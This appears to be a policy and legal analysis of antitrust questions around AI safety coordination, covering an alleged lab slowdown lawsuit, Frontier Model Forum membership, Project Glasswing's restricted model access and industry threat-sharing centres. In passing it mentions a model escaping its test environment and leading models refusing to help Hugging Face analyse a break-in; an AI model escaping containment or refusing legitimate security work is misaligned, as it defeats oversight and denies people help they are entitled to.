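The dispute over exemptions intensified in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that labs should coordinate to slow AI development. He wrote that government mediation would help and that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company would not wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Stan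 (2026) describes these events in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

On 18 September, four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) described the potential victims as paid subscribers. The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents. The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies' safety fears are fake, and they have little need to, because in the engineers' case of 1978 the Supreme Court rejected safety as a justification for restraining competition.

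The plaintiffs also argue that the companies' request for a waiver shows they knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent. If courts accept this, a lab that asks for legal clarity will strengthen the case against itself. The argument is the best available evidence that uncertainty about antitrust law does real harm, although the suit challenges the alleged slowdown, not the exchange of warnings.

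According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The administration's phrase implies that the exemption would protect established companies from newcomers. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes FTC chair Ferguson as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation. He presented this as a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

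Congress had considered a narrower antitrust exemption before the dispute began. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a limited one in the defence legislation earlier in the year.

The case for an exemption starts from the race between labs. Felstead argues that a single lab that stopped would achieve little, since another would take the lead. An effective pause therefore has to be collective, and each lab must be able to verify that the others have stopped. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the danger is under control. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small, but labs have little assurance that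 others will follow. A formal agreement gives more assurance but may be illegal per se. Having every lab contract separately with the same auditor falls between these options in both legal risk and assurance.

Features such as firm commitments, verification and penalties make a pause work, but they are also the evidence a plaintiff needs to prove an agreement. Better drafting cannot remove that conflict, so the case for legislation is much stronger for pauses than for ordinary warnings. Federal officials could promise not to sue, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue.

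The "moat" objection depends on who must slow down. An agreement that bound only the leading labs would let everyone else catch up. But if the leaders also obtained rules that held back smaller developers, the slowdown would preserve their lead. Even without such rules, the leaders could save a great deal by racing less, while subscribers paid the same price for products that improved more slowly. The objection is therefore stronger when it concerns harm to customers, who could lose in either case, than when it concerns harm to newcomers.

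A slowdown also needs wider membership than a warning system. Six labs can usefully warn each other about a jailbreak, but they cannot slow the frontier if a capable lab outside the group keeps going. The defendants in *Buist* include SpaceXAI, which has never belonged to the FMF. Price-fixing likewise needs almost every competitor to take part, so the wide participation that makes a pause effective also makes it look more like a cartel to an antitrust lawyer.

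Opponents also say that existing law is flexible enough. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that labs already have several routes to collective safety work, with different degrees of protection and oversight. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether an agreed slowdown needs special protection or whether current principles can recognise genuine, narrowly tailored safety work. The existing routes are probably enough for sharing jailbreaks, tests and accident reports. They are a weak basis for a promise not to release a model, because under the per se rule labs could not defend the promise by showing that it was narrow and sincere.

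Felstead would prefer that Congress require developers to stop when their models cross defined danger levels, but considers such a law unlikely in the near future. Companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring with each other, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear, and the government would decide when to stop instead of the labs. If Congress chose an exemption instead, it could make the Banks–Schiff bill safer by setting an expiry date and requiring both approval before a delay takes effect and a published summary of each agreement. Waiting for approval could be a serious drawback if a lab found a dangerous ability only days before a planned release, so an emergency pause of a few weeks might need to start on notice alone.

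## Membership rules as barriers to entry

The plaintiffs in *Buist* object to what rival labs may have agreed among themselves. A company that the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) turned away could instead complain that the members' cooperation had made them harder to compete with. Whether it had a case would depend partly on whether the membership rules create a barrier to entry, which is a cost or restriction that newcomers to a market bear and established firms do not. Being shut out of safety information that rivals share could be such a barrier. The huge cost of training a frontier model is not one by this definition, because the established labs had to pay it too.

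### How a consortium could hold back newcomers

A safety consortium can hold back newcomers by withholding information that lowers its members' costs, by setting requirements that only large companies can afford, or by giving its members a reputation that customers or regulators reward.

Withheld information hurts small companies most. Suppose that a safe model needs defences against 300 kinds of jailbreak, and that each kind costs $20,000 to find. Six members that divide the search equally spend $1 million each. Tarn, the invented developer whose model scored 70, has to spend the full $6 million. If Tarn sells $30 million of services a year, the extra $5 million is 17 per cent of its sales. For a lab that sells $10 billion, it would be 0.05 per cent. The members' cooperation makes six widely used models cheaper to protect without raising Tarn's costs, so Tarn can reasonably complain only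 about being excluded.

Expensive requirements are a heavier burden for small companies. A $2 million outside audit equals 7 per cent of Tarn's sales but 0.02 per cent of the large lab's. The audit is not strictly a barrier to entry, since both companies pay for it, but it could still keep Tarn out of the market. A consortium's conditions bind only its members at first, but they would affect Tarn if customers, insurers or lawmakers came to expect the same of every developer, which could happen quickly. On 3 December 2026 the Trump administration's AI task force and company leaders set an end-of-month deadline for hiring external safety auditors, under a nonbinding accord with frontier labs, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A bank that buys AI services might soon ask every supplier for an auditor's report, including suppliers outside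 the accord.

Membership can improve a firm's reputation even if members learn nothing useful from one another. A hospital that cannot judge the safety of a model may prefer a supplier that belongs to a well-known safety body, and an official who wants the industry's opinion may call that body first. Tarn cannot overcome this by building a safer model if buyers cannot check that it is safer. The effect is probably weak at present because the FMF does not certify products, but it would be much stronger for a body that did.

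### The law on group exclusion

US law lets companies cooperate without admitting everyone, but it limits their power to use admission against competitors. The main precedent is the Supreme Court's *Associated Press v. United States* (1945). The Associated Press (AP) was a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers that pooled their news. Members had to give AP their local news and could not sell it to anyone else. They included 1,179 of the country's 1,803 English-language dailies and accounted for 83 per cent of those dailies' circulation.

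A newspaper that did not compete with any member of the Associated Press (AP) could join without paying an entry fee if the directors agreed. A competing newspaper needed its rival's consent. If the rival objected, the applicant had to win a majority vote of the members, give up any exclusive rights to other news services, and pay 10 per cent of everything AP had charged existing members in the same field since 1900. For a new morning paper in New York, the payment came to $1,432,142.73.

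The Court held that these by-laws restrained trade on their face, so the government did not have to prove that they had already done harm. AP argued that other agencies also sold news and that nobody had shown its own to be indispensable, but the Court did not require proof of indispensability. It was enough that a newspaper without AP news would more than likely be at a disadvantage against a rival that had it. Good motives would not have made the by-laws lawful either.

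The remedy let AP keep restricting admission, but members could no longer set or waive conditions for an applicant in their own city and field, and the by-laws had to state that admission decisions would not consider the effect on competition. The Court also declined to hold that the ban on supplying news to non-members was illegal by itself. A group may therefore keep its information private, provided that it does not exclude applicants to protect its members from competition.

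The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the subject in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). In 1978, the members of Northwest, a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops, expelled Pacific without giving a reason or a hearing. Pacific could still buy at the same price, but it lost a yearly rebate, which had been about $10,000 in its last year as a member. It argued that an expulsion without a hearing was a boycott and illegal per se.

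The Court disagreed, because antitrust law does not require a joint venture to give anyone a hearing. It held that a plaintiff can rely on the per se rule against such a cooperative only if it shows that the group has market power or "exclusive access to an element essential to effective competition". Otherwise the rule of reason applies, and the plaintiff has to show harm to competition as well as to itself. However, Pacific said that Northwest's stated reason was a pretext, and the Court accepted that a court might infer a wish to harm a competitor if an expulsion had little to do with the cooperative's legitimate purposes.

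The two decisions are compatible but differ in what an outsider must prove. Under *Associated Press*, an outsider can win without proving that what it lacks is indispensable, but under *Northwest*, it must show that the group controls something important if it wants to skip the full inquiry into effects. Later courts have read *Associated Press* narrowly. In *Flaa v. Hollywood Foreign Press Association* (2022), a federal appeals court distinguished it as a case about a large organisation that explicitly excluded competitors and forbade its members to deal with non-members.

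### The FMF's criteria and a refused applicant

The Associated Press made entry easy for newspapers that did not compete with its members and hard for those that did. The Frontier Model Forum does nearly the opposite, because applicants must be able to develop or deploy frontier models, and almost any company that can do so competes with the members. The criteria are therefore poorly suited to excluding competitors in general, though they could still favour large competitors over small ones.

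Requiring members to have highly capable models suits a body that deals with risks specific to frontier models, and a court would probably accept the rule as reasonable. But the main danger in admitting an applicant is that it might leak secrets, and the capability of its model has little to do with that. A company with a weaker model might keep a jailbreak secret just as well, and its customers would face the same attackers.

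Companies can easily meet the requirement to acknowledge frontier risks and publish safety guidelines. METR's list of companies with published safety policies includes Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA, none of which is a member. The requirement mainly excludes companies that deny that frontier models are especially dangerous. Members might reasonably doubt that such a company would handle shared information carefully.

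A small company like Tarn could also set up a review process that can stop a launch, since it would only need to give one senior engineer that authority. This condition matters for trust because a company that never delays a release may not act on a warning.

The requirement to support outside evaluations and studies of AI's effects on society is harder to justify as a condition of receiving warnings. Tarn could use a report about a jailbreak without supporting either. The FMF could answer that companies that fund no research still benefit from the research other companies fund. That is a good reason to ask for a contribution, but not to require that it include studies of AI's effects on society.

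The commitment to pay for at least three years also guards against free-riding, and it applies to current members too. If members split the FMF's 2025 revenue equally, each would pay about $500,000, which is 1.7 per cent of Tarn's sales. A fee that rose with a company's revenue would serve the same purpose and cost newcomers less. The FMF may already charge this way, but it does not publish its fees.

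The criteria are less of a problem than the people who apply them, since every director works for a competitor of the applicant. The court ordered AP to bar competitors from setting or waiving conditions, and to state that the effect on competition would not count in admission decisions. The FMF's published criteria contain neither safeguard. Asking competing directors to stand aside would not help, because in Tarn's case nobody would be left to vote. An independent panel could decide instead, perhaps after the members' security staff had checked whether the applicant could protect confidential material.

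Suppose that Tarn meets every condition and the board refuses it without giving a reason. If Tarn sued, it could easily show that the members had acted together, but under *Northwest* it would not be entitled to an explanation. To use the per se rule, it would have to show market power or control of something essential. The members' share of the market is large, but the FMF could quote Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official. He said in March 2026 that the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs" and that he saw no current problem of concentration, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Rivalry among five leaders is weak evidence that a sixth company can enter, though it would help the defence. The FMF could also point out that xAI and several Chinese labs have built strong models without being members.

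A court would therefore probably apply the rule of reason, and Tarn would have to show that its exclusion made the whole market less competitive. That is hard for a company with $30 million in sales. Its best evidence would be a sign of pretext, such as a message from a director worried about losing customers to Tarn. If its only evidence were the unexplained refusal, it would probably lose. If Tarn won, the remedy in the AP case suggests a court would order the FMF to consider the application without regard to whether Tarn competes with its members, but would not make the FMF publish its members' jailbreaks.

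Some supporters of looser antitrust rules also accept limits on exclusion. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information* asked US agencies for a safe harbour for cooperation on AI safety and security. It also quoted Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, who would deny protection to "exclusionary access rules lacking technical or investment-based justification". The Frontier Model Forum's capability and review conditions would probably pass Abbott's test, but refusing a qualified company without explanation would not.

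### Is the FMF a barrier now?

The claim that the Frontier Model Forum already keeps competitors out assumes that the information its members share is valuable, that outsiders cannot get it elsewhere at a similar cost, and that safety does not justify withholding it.

The value of the information is uncertain. The FMF says that sharing has led to concrete improvements, but it publishes no figures, and in FAR.AI's tests xAI's model did no worse than Google's. Warnings about jailbreaks may also lose their value within weeks, as developers fix the flaws and replace their models. That seems to weaken the claim that membership rules are a barrier to entry, though how much depends on whether an outsider lacks only past warnings or current ones too. Suppose that members receive one warning a week, and that each warning loses half its value every two weeks. Eight weeks after joining, a new member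 would have 94 per cent of the protection that long-standing members had. A company that stayed outside and heard every warning eight weeks late would never have more than about 6 per cent.

Other safety information, such as an account of how a model escaped from its test environment or a good method of testing for biological knowledge, may be useful for years. The FMF publishes much of its work on methods, and the most detailed known account of an escape became public in August 2026. The barrier to entry therefore depends mainly on how many new, specific warnings FMF members share with each other, and nobody outside the FMF knows that number.

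Outsiders can instead read the threat reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish, hire companies that specialise in attacking models, or find jailbreaks themselves with public techniques, as AI Frontiers described. The Open Secure AI Alliance, with more than 120 members, could become a competing pool, much as other news agencies competed with AP. These alternatives weaken the second premise but don't refute it. AP lost in court even though it had competitors, and the economic effect depends on what a substitute costs. Tarn can find all 300 jailbreaks in the example without the members' help, but it pays six times as much.

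The FMF's best defence of restricted membership is the risk of leaks. That risk justifies secrecy about working jailbreaks far better than secrecy about containment failures, and it is a weaker reason to exclude a company whose security is as good as a member's.

The FMF's criteria are public and the same for everyone, so an applicant knows in advance what it needs to do. This is an advantage over a group that admits whomever it likes. Published rules can still be unfair, however. AP's by-laws were also in writing, and a New York publisher could calculate the exact price of entry. The FMF's criteria also leave the board to judge what counts as evidence of expertise or of a good review process. If the FMF reported how many companies had applied, how many it had refused, and on which condition, outsiders could see how the board uses that discretion.

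Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) proposed that government encourage cooperation on safety through a supervised process that includes civil society, so that the cooperation could not mask an anticompetitive alliance. A supervisor could examine membership refusals that applicants cannot contest. To do this properly, the supervisor would have to learn members' secrets, which members may resist.

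The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is probably only a minor barrier to entry, based on current evidence. Labs outside it have reached or come close to the frontier, and no rejected applicant has complained publicly. The barrier would grow if the information members exchange became much more useful, or if customers or the law began to treat membership as proof of safety.

### Project Glasswing

The clearest case of restricted access in 2026 involved a model rather than a membership body. On 7 April Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that the company would not release the model to the public. It instead gave the model to selected organisations to find and fix flaws, which Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described as an urgent attempt to use these abilities for defence.

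The eleven launch partners were three cloud providers (Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services), four hardware makers (NVIDIA, Cisco, Apple and Broadcom), the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using it, and the partners agreed to share information and good practice with one another as far as they could.

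Madhavi Singh argued in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that the project might violate section 1 of the Sherman Act. Google could secure its browser before competing browser makers could do the same. The partners included CrowdStrike but not smaller security firms. Outsiders did not know how Anthropic had decided which companies ran critical infrastructure. The partners' shared practices could also become industry standards that newcomers would struggle to meet. Singh noted that OpenAI had once withheld GPT-2 as too dangerous, but the large-scale harms it expected never occurred.

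The comparison with GPT-2 has not held up well. Mythos Preview found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The complaint about the head start is much stronger, because companies with early access could repair their products months before their rivals could use an equivalent tool, and security firms could learn how to sell services based on it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that advantage in the industry used to come mainly from talent, data and infrastructure, but now also came from access to models.

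Singh's legal argument treats the project as plainly a joint action, but Anthropic appears to have chosen the partners itself. A company may generally choose its own customers, and in the AP case the Supreme Court said that a reporter's contract to write exclusively for one newspaper might well be reasonable. The argument would be stronger if the partners had agreed among themselves whom to leave out. Their exchange of information is a joint action, but it concerned software flaws, technical material that US agencies have long treated as posing little antitrust risk.

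Singh proposed a business review letter from the Justice Department as a remedy, which could limit how long the exclusivity lasted and what partners could use the model for. The department issued such letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to cooperate. Such a letter would have suited Glasswing, because the main danger to competition was that partners might use the model to improve their products in ways unrelated to security.

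Anthropic's own explanation was that it had no safeguards strong enough to stop people from using the model for attacks. It also expected other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, so defenders had little time. If that was the real reason, access should have widened as safeguards improved, and it did:

| Date (2026) | Who could use the models |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations, including the launch partners |
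| 2 June | About 150 more in over 15 countries, once they met Anthropic's security requirements |
| 9 June | The public, through Claude Fable 5, which blocks risky requests; existing partners, through Mythos 5 |
| Mid-June | Nobody, after a US export-control order covering both models |
| Late June | More than 100 "trusted" US organisations, for Mythos 5 |
| 21 August | Users of Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for scanning software, which began to run on Mythos 5 |
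| 6 October | Any security team that applies and passes Anthropic's checks, at one of three levels of access |

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the June expansion, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports the public release, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes the August step. The price also fell. Partners were to pay $25 per million input tokens (the units of text a model processes) for Mythos Preview once their credits ran out, while Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $8 for the latest version.

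This record supports Anthropic's explanation, though the company did not make every access decision itself. In late June, the US government decided that Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 again and to whom (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations*, 2026). A refused company may therefore have needed approval from both Anthropic and the government, and antitrust law could reach only Anthropic.

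Safety is a better explanation for Anthropic's limit on the number of users than for its choice of users. For most of the organisations that joined in June, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing organisations this way makes sense if the goal is to protect as many people as possible, but it also favours large suppliers. A small browser maker would have to beat companies that already have the model before it could reach 100 million users.

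The head start lasted about six months, from April until security teams in general could apply. That is long enough to matter in a fast-moving industry but too short to exclude anyone permanently. Organisations outside the group were still at a disadvantage during that time. In July, leading commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the break-in.

### The unpublished White House framework

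Knowing the rules early can also give established companies an advantage. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 on AI innovation and security gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models. Under the framework, the government and selected "trusted partners" may examine a model for up to 30 days before its public release.

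*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agencies met their deadline, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The fullest public account, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and Microsoft, went through the framework with officials on 4 August. Only the companies at the meeting received the details, and the level of model capability that triggers a review is secret.

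In September more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish its AI review framework. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) broke the news of their letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), they argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs while everyone else works without knowing what the framework contains. Smaller and open-source developers had mostly not been part of the preview. By 13 October the framework was still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers and who has access to it among the open questions.

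Suppose that Tarn, a small developer, plans to release a model on 1 March but learns on 20 February that officials want 30 days with it before release. The release, marketing and customer contracts would all slip by about three weeks. If the model would bring in $2.5 million a month, the delay would cost Tarn roughly $1.8 million. A company that had seen the framework would have submitted its model in January and avoided the loss.

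Tarn probably could not ignore the framework in practice, even though it is voluntary. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that companies have no real room to refuse once the White House considers a model a security risk. In late June, OpenAI had already limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved the partners one by one.

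Officials have a better argument for keeping the testing threshold secret, because publishing it could show attackers what the government fears and help developers train a model to score just below it. That argument does not justify hiding the timetable, the contact point, the appeal process or the rules for choosing trusted partners, which the government could publish without revealing the tests.

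The exemption for open models weakens the entry-barrier argument further. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the review would not apply to these models. A small company that releases its weights can go ahead without knowing the framework. Early knowledge therefore matters mainly to small developers of closed models, such as Tarn. However, officials told the August meeting only that open-weight models were outside the review for now, so the exemption may not last.

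高 reported that the open-weight developers Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA oppose early limits on the models themselves. They say that open models increase competition and help defenders, and that without them a few closed companies would monopolise the market. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity and spread innovation faster. All three companies sell products or services that benefit from widely available models, and NVIDIA's chips run these models regardless of who developed them.

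Meta and Microsoft also belong to the FMF and were at the White House meeting. Unlike small developers of open models, they can argue for openness knowing what the closed groups discuss. As large companies, they also have less to fear from compliance costs. Hugging Face's Clem Delangue, who objects to labs working in secret, has a stronger claim to speak for outsiders because his company was harmed by a failure it had no part in.

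## What information-sharing centres in other industries show

Banks, local governments and federal agencies have shared warnings about computer attacks for more than two decades, under both closed and open membership. Their experience is the closest evidence on how membership rules affect sharing. But most of that evidence is about attacks from outside, whereas many of an AI lab's most sensitive facts are about its own models.

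### How an ISAC works

An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) pools an industry's warnings about security threats. The idea entered US policy in May 1998, when President Clinton signed a directive on protecting the systems the country depends on, such as banking, power and water. Private companies owned most of those systems, so officials could not see most attacks on them. The directive encouraged the owners to set up a centre for collecting, analysing and passing on warnings, and left its design to them. Each industry ended up building its own, starting with finance in 1999.

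Suppose a bank's security staff find malicious software in an email to the payroll office. They send the ISAC the sender's address, the file's digital fingerprint and a note on what the attacker seemed to want. The ISAC's staff remove any customer details, and the bank's name unless it agrees to be named, then compare the report with others. If three more banks have received the same file, the staff can warn members of a campaign and suggest how to block it.

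The warning carries a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of markings that security teams worldwide use to limit how widely a message is shared. FIRST, an international association of such teams, maintains the protocol, whose current version dates from 2022.

| Label | Who may see the message |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who received it, for example at a meeting |
| Amber + strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
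| Amber | The same people, and clients who need the information to protect themselves |
| Green | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

The protocol is a convention, not a law. A member that forwards an amber message to a journalist risks losing the others' trust, and perhaps its membership. The labels let the sender decide who may see each message, so an ISAC can admit many organisations without showing all of them everything. The Frontier Model Forum's (FMF) May 2026 brief on information sharing mentions no such labels. With them, a lab whose test environment had failed could send technical details to a few companies under amber and a general warning to every developer under clear.

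### Finance: vetted members and graded fees

Banks, insurers and other financial firms own and fund the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), a non-profit. It checks who applicants are and binds members to confidentiality, but it does not require them to be large or technically advanced, so a credit union with two branches can join the same body as JPMorganChase.

Fees rise with a firm's size. On a fee scale FS-ISAC used in the 2010s, the smallest firms paid a few hundred dollars a year and the largest about $50,000. If the FMF's members had split its 2025 revenue equally, each would have paid ten times that top fee.

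Big banks employ people who can investigate an attack in detail, so they can contribute the most information, while small banks mostly receive it. The big banks have reasons to accept this, because small banks use the same payment networks and a warning about a fraudulent email hardly helps a credit union take customers from a global bank.

In 2016, eight of the largest banks formed a smaller group within FS-ISAC to work on threats that could damage the whole financial system. Small banks were outside that group but continued to receive FS-ISAC's ordinary warnings. The FMF resembles the smaller group, but it is not part of a larger body that could pass useful information to the rest of the industry.

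FS-ISAC's best-known success came after September 2012, when attackers began flooding US banks' websites with traffic to knock them offline. Over the following months, banks that were hit early passed on the details so that later targets could prepare. This account comes mostly from FS-ISAC, a private body that no government inspector audits, and from its members. It is plausible, because the same attackers hit one bank after another, but it does not show how much damage the sharing prevented.

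### State and local government: free, then paid

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), run by the non-profit Center for Internet Security, serves US states, cities, school districts, public hospitals and tribal governments. Federal support began in 2005, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026), and members got a security operations centre at no cost.

Much of MS-ISAC's information comes from equipment that its members use to protect themselves. The centre collects data from about 400,000 computers and other devices and from nearly 1,100 sensors that monitor networks for intruders. A small town can therefore contribute even if nobody there writes a report, which reduces the free-riding that economists expect in such groups.

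In 2025 the federal government ended a $10 million partnership with the Center for Internet Security. It argued that MS-ISAC duplicated other federal programmes, according to Government Technology's *Texas Purchases Statewide MS-ISAC Membership Under New Model*. The money stopped on 30 September, and MS-ISAC began charging fees. Cybersecurity Dive reported what had happened to its membership eight months later:

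| | When funding ended | Eight months later |
|---|---|---|
| All members | 18,574 | 5,618 |
| States and territories | 56 | 23 |

MS-ISAC's membership had fallen by 70 per cent. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies there lost their access. Kentucky decided that membership was not worth the price. Some of the lost members had probably made little use of the service, since they had no reason to leave while membership was free, and MS-ISAC began by removing non-paying members that used few of its services.

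Small members could stay if somebody else paid. Fifteen states bought memberships for all their local governments, and these purchases account for 2,895 of the remaining members. StateTech's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model* (2026) had counted eleven such states in February. Texas's deal covered more than 6,000 public bodies until November 2026, but MS-ISAC's entire membership was smaller than that in mid-2026, so many of those bodies had presumably not signed up. The Center for Internet Security also gave free or cheaper membership to 254 of the 1,592 members with annual budgets under $25 million.

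The Center for Internet Security's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* describes the effect on the Center's threat intelligence as minimal overall and in some respects positive. The Center was trying to sell memberships at the time, and no outsider has checked the claim. But it is believable, because the amount of data from members' equipment fell only slightly. The members that left seem to have mainly received warnings rather than contributed data, so the quality of the warnings could hold up while thousands of small governments stopped getting them.

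Losing membership can also cost a town money, because insurers consider it when they sell cyber insurance and pay claims.

### Automated Indicator Sharing: open to almost anyone

Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) is a free federal service through which computers exchange technical signs of attacks, such as the internet address of a malicious server. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), launched it in March 2016. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), any public or private organisation, including foreign ones, could join after signing an agreement.

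A participant's system submits each sign of an attack, called an indicator, in a standard format. Software looks for personal information and refers doubtful cases to a person. CISA hides the source's identity, and the system sends the indicator to the other participants in real time. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives the numbers for each year:

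| Year | Participants | Indicators shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

The 2022 collapse happened mostly because one federal body, which had shared about nine million indicators, stopped sharing them. The 2024 recovery came from one cybersecurity platform, which supplied 89 per cent of the indicators in the feed open to everyone and 83 per cent of those in the federal feed. Without that platform, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million. The total also probably counts many indicators twice, because it adds the feeds together and the platform put more than four million indicators into each.

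Participants could receive the indicators quickly but often could not do much with them. A hospital cannot tell from a bare internet address who is using it, whether hospitals are a target, or whether blocking it would also cut off a legitimate website. In a report on 2017 and 2018, the inspector general attributed the poor quality partly to the small number of participants who contributed and partly to a shortage of staff. The inspector general's next report, on 2019 and 2020, again found limited progress on quality. Defense One (2022) reported that most indicators lacked the context people needed to act. CISA later added a score to help participants decide which indicators to trust.

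Small organisations still faced obstacles even though entry was free, because participants need software that can read the standard format and staff who can sort the results. CISA officials told the inspector general that many security products did not fully support the format.

Participation in AIS rose for four years and then fell under the same rules on who could join, so openness alone is unlikely to explain why it disappointed. *The Record* reported that the inspector general blamed CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. Openness did directly limit some sharing. Some federal bodies were reluctant to put information in the feed that everybody could read and preferred the federal one. Others could share only within their own sector, and AIS had no feeds for single sectors. Narrower feeds might have solved this problem without excluding anyone from the service.

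The decline also bears on the argument that legal risk keeps companies from sharing. Two-thirds of participants left between 2020 and 2024, even though the 2015 Act protected them throughout. The Internet Governance Project (2026) says the real barrier is that government-run clearinghouses fail to provide useful information in time. AIS supports that view for ordinary attack data, but it provides little evidence on whether AI labs need legal protection to name suspicious customers or agree on action against them.

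| | FS-ISAC | MS-ISAC | AIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who contributes | Probably large firms most of all, but there are no public figures | Members' equipment, as well as their staff | Very few participants |
| Who mostly receives | Small firms | Small local governments | Most participants |
| Speed | Alerts after a check by staff | Continuous data, with alerts and reports | Real time |
| Usefulness | Good, according to members | Steady after the cuts, according to its operator | Weak, according to repeated audits |
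| Small organisations | Low fees | Many left when fees began | Free, but they need suitable software and staff |

### Studies of who takes part

There is little independent evidence on ISACs. The AIS audits are the most detailed, but they rely on CISA's own data, interviews with its staff and small samples of indicators. For the 2025 report, the inspector general asked 135 participants for their views. Only 10 replied, all private organisations, and they found AIS useful. Their replies are a poor guide to the views of the other 125, because participants who like a service may be more likely to answer questions about it.

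*To Share or Not to Share* (Mermoud et al., 2019) studied the Swiss government's information-sharing centre, a closed group of organisations that run critical infrastructure. In questionnaires from 262 members, attitudes and beliefs were related to how much members shared. The members reported their own behaviour, so the study cannot show that changing someone's attitude would make them share more. But it suggests that admitting people to a vetted group is not enough to make them contribute.

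By contrast, the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, which volunteers formed in 2020, was an open group and grew to more than 4,000 members. *Helping Hands* (Bouwman et al., 2022) found that the information it handled mostly repeated what existing industry sources had. An automatic check with a high threshold often kept members' own discoveries off the coalition's public list of malicious websites. The list was more valuable where it covered COVID-19 scams, because existing services had already detected only 25 per cent of those sites when the coalition listed them, compared with 58 per cent of all the sites on the list.

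That result gives some support to the FMF's preference for a narrow scope. It also shows that a group can have a narrow subject and still be open to thousands of people. None of these studies tested whether members suffered fewer successful attacks than similar non-members. That comparison would be difficult because organisations that join probably already take security more seriously.

### How far the comparison carries to AI

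ISAC members mostly warn each other about outsiders who attack them all. AI labs share some information of this kind. If a network of fake accounts is copying one lab's model, other labs can look for the same payment details and patterns of use. ISAC experience suggests that many organisations can receive such warnings safely if someone checks and explains them.

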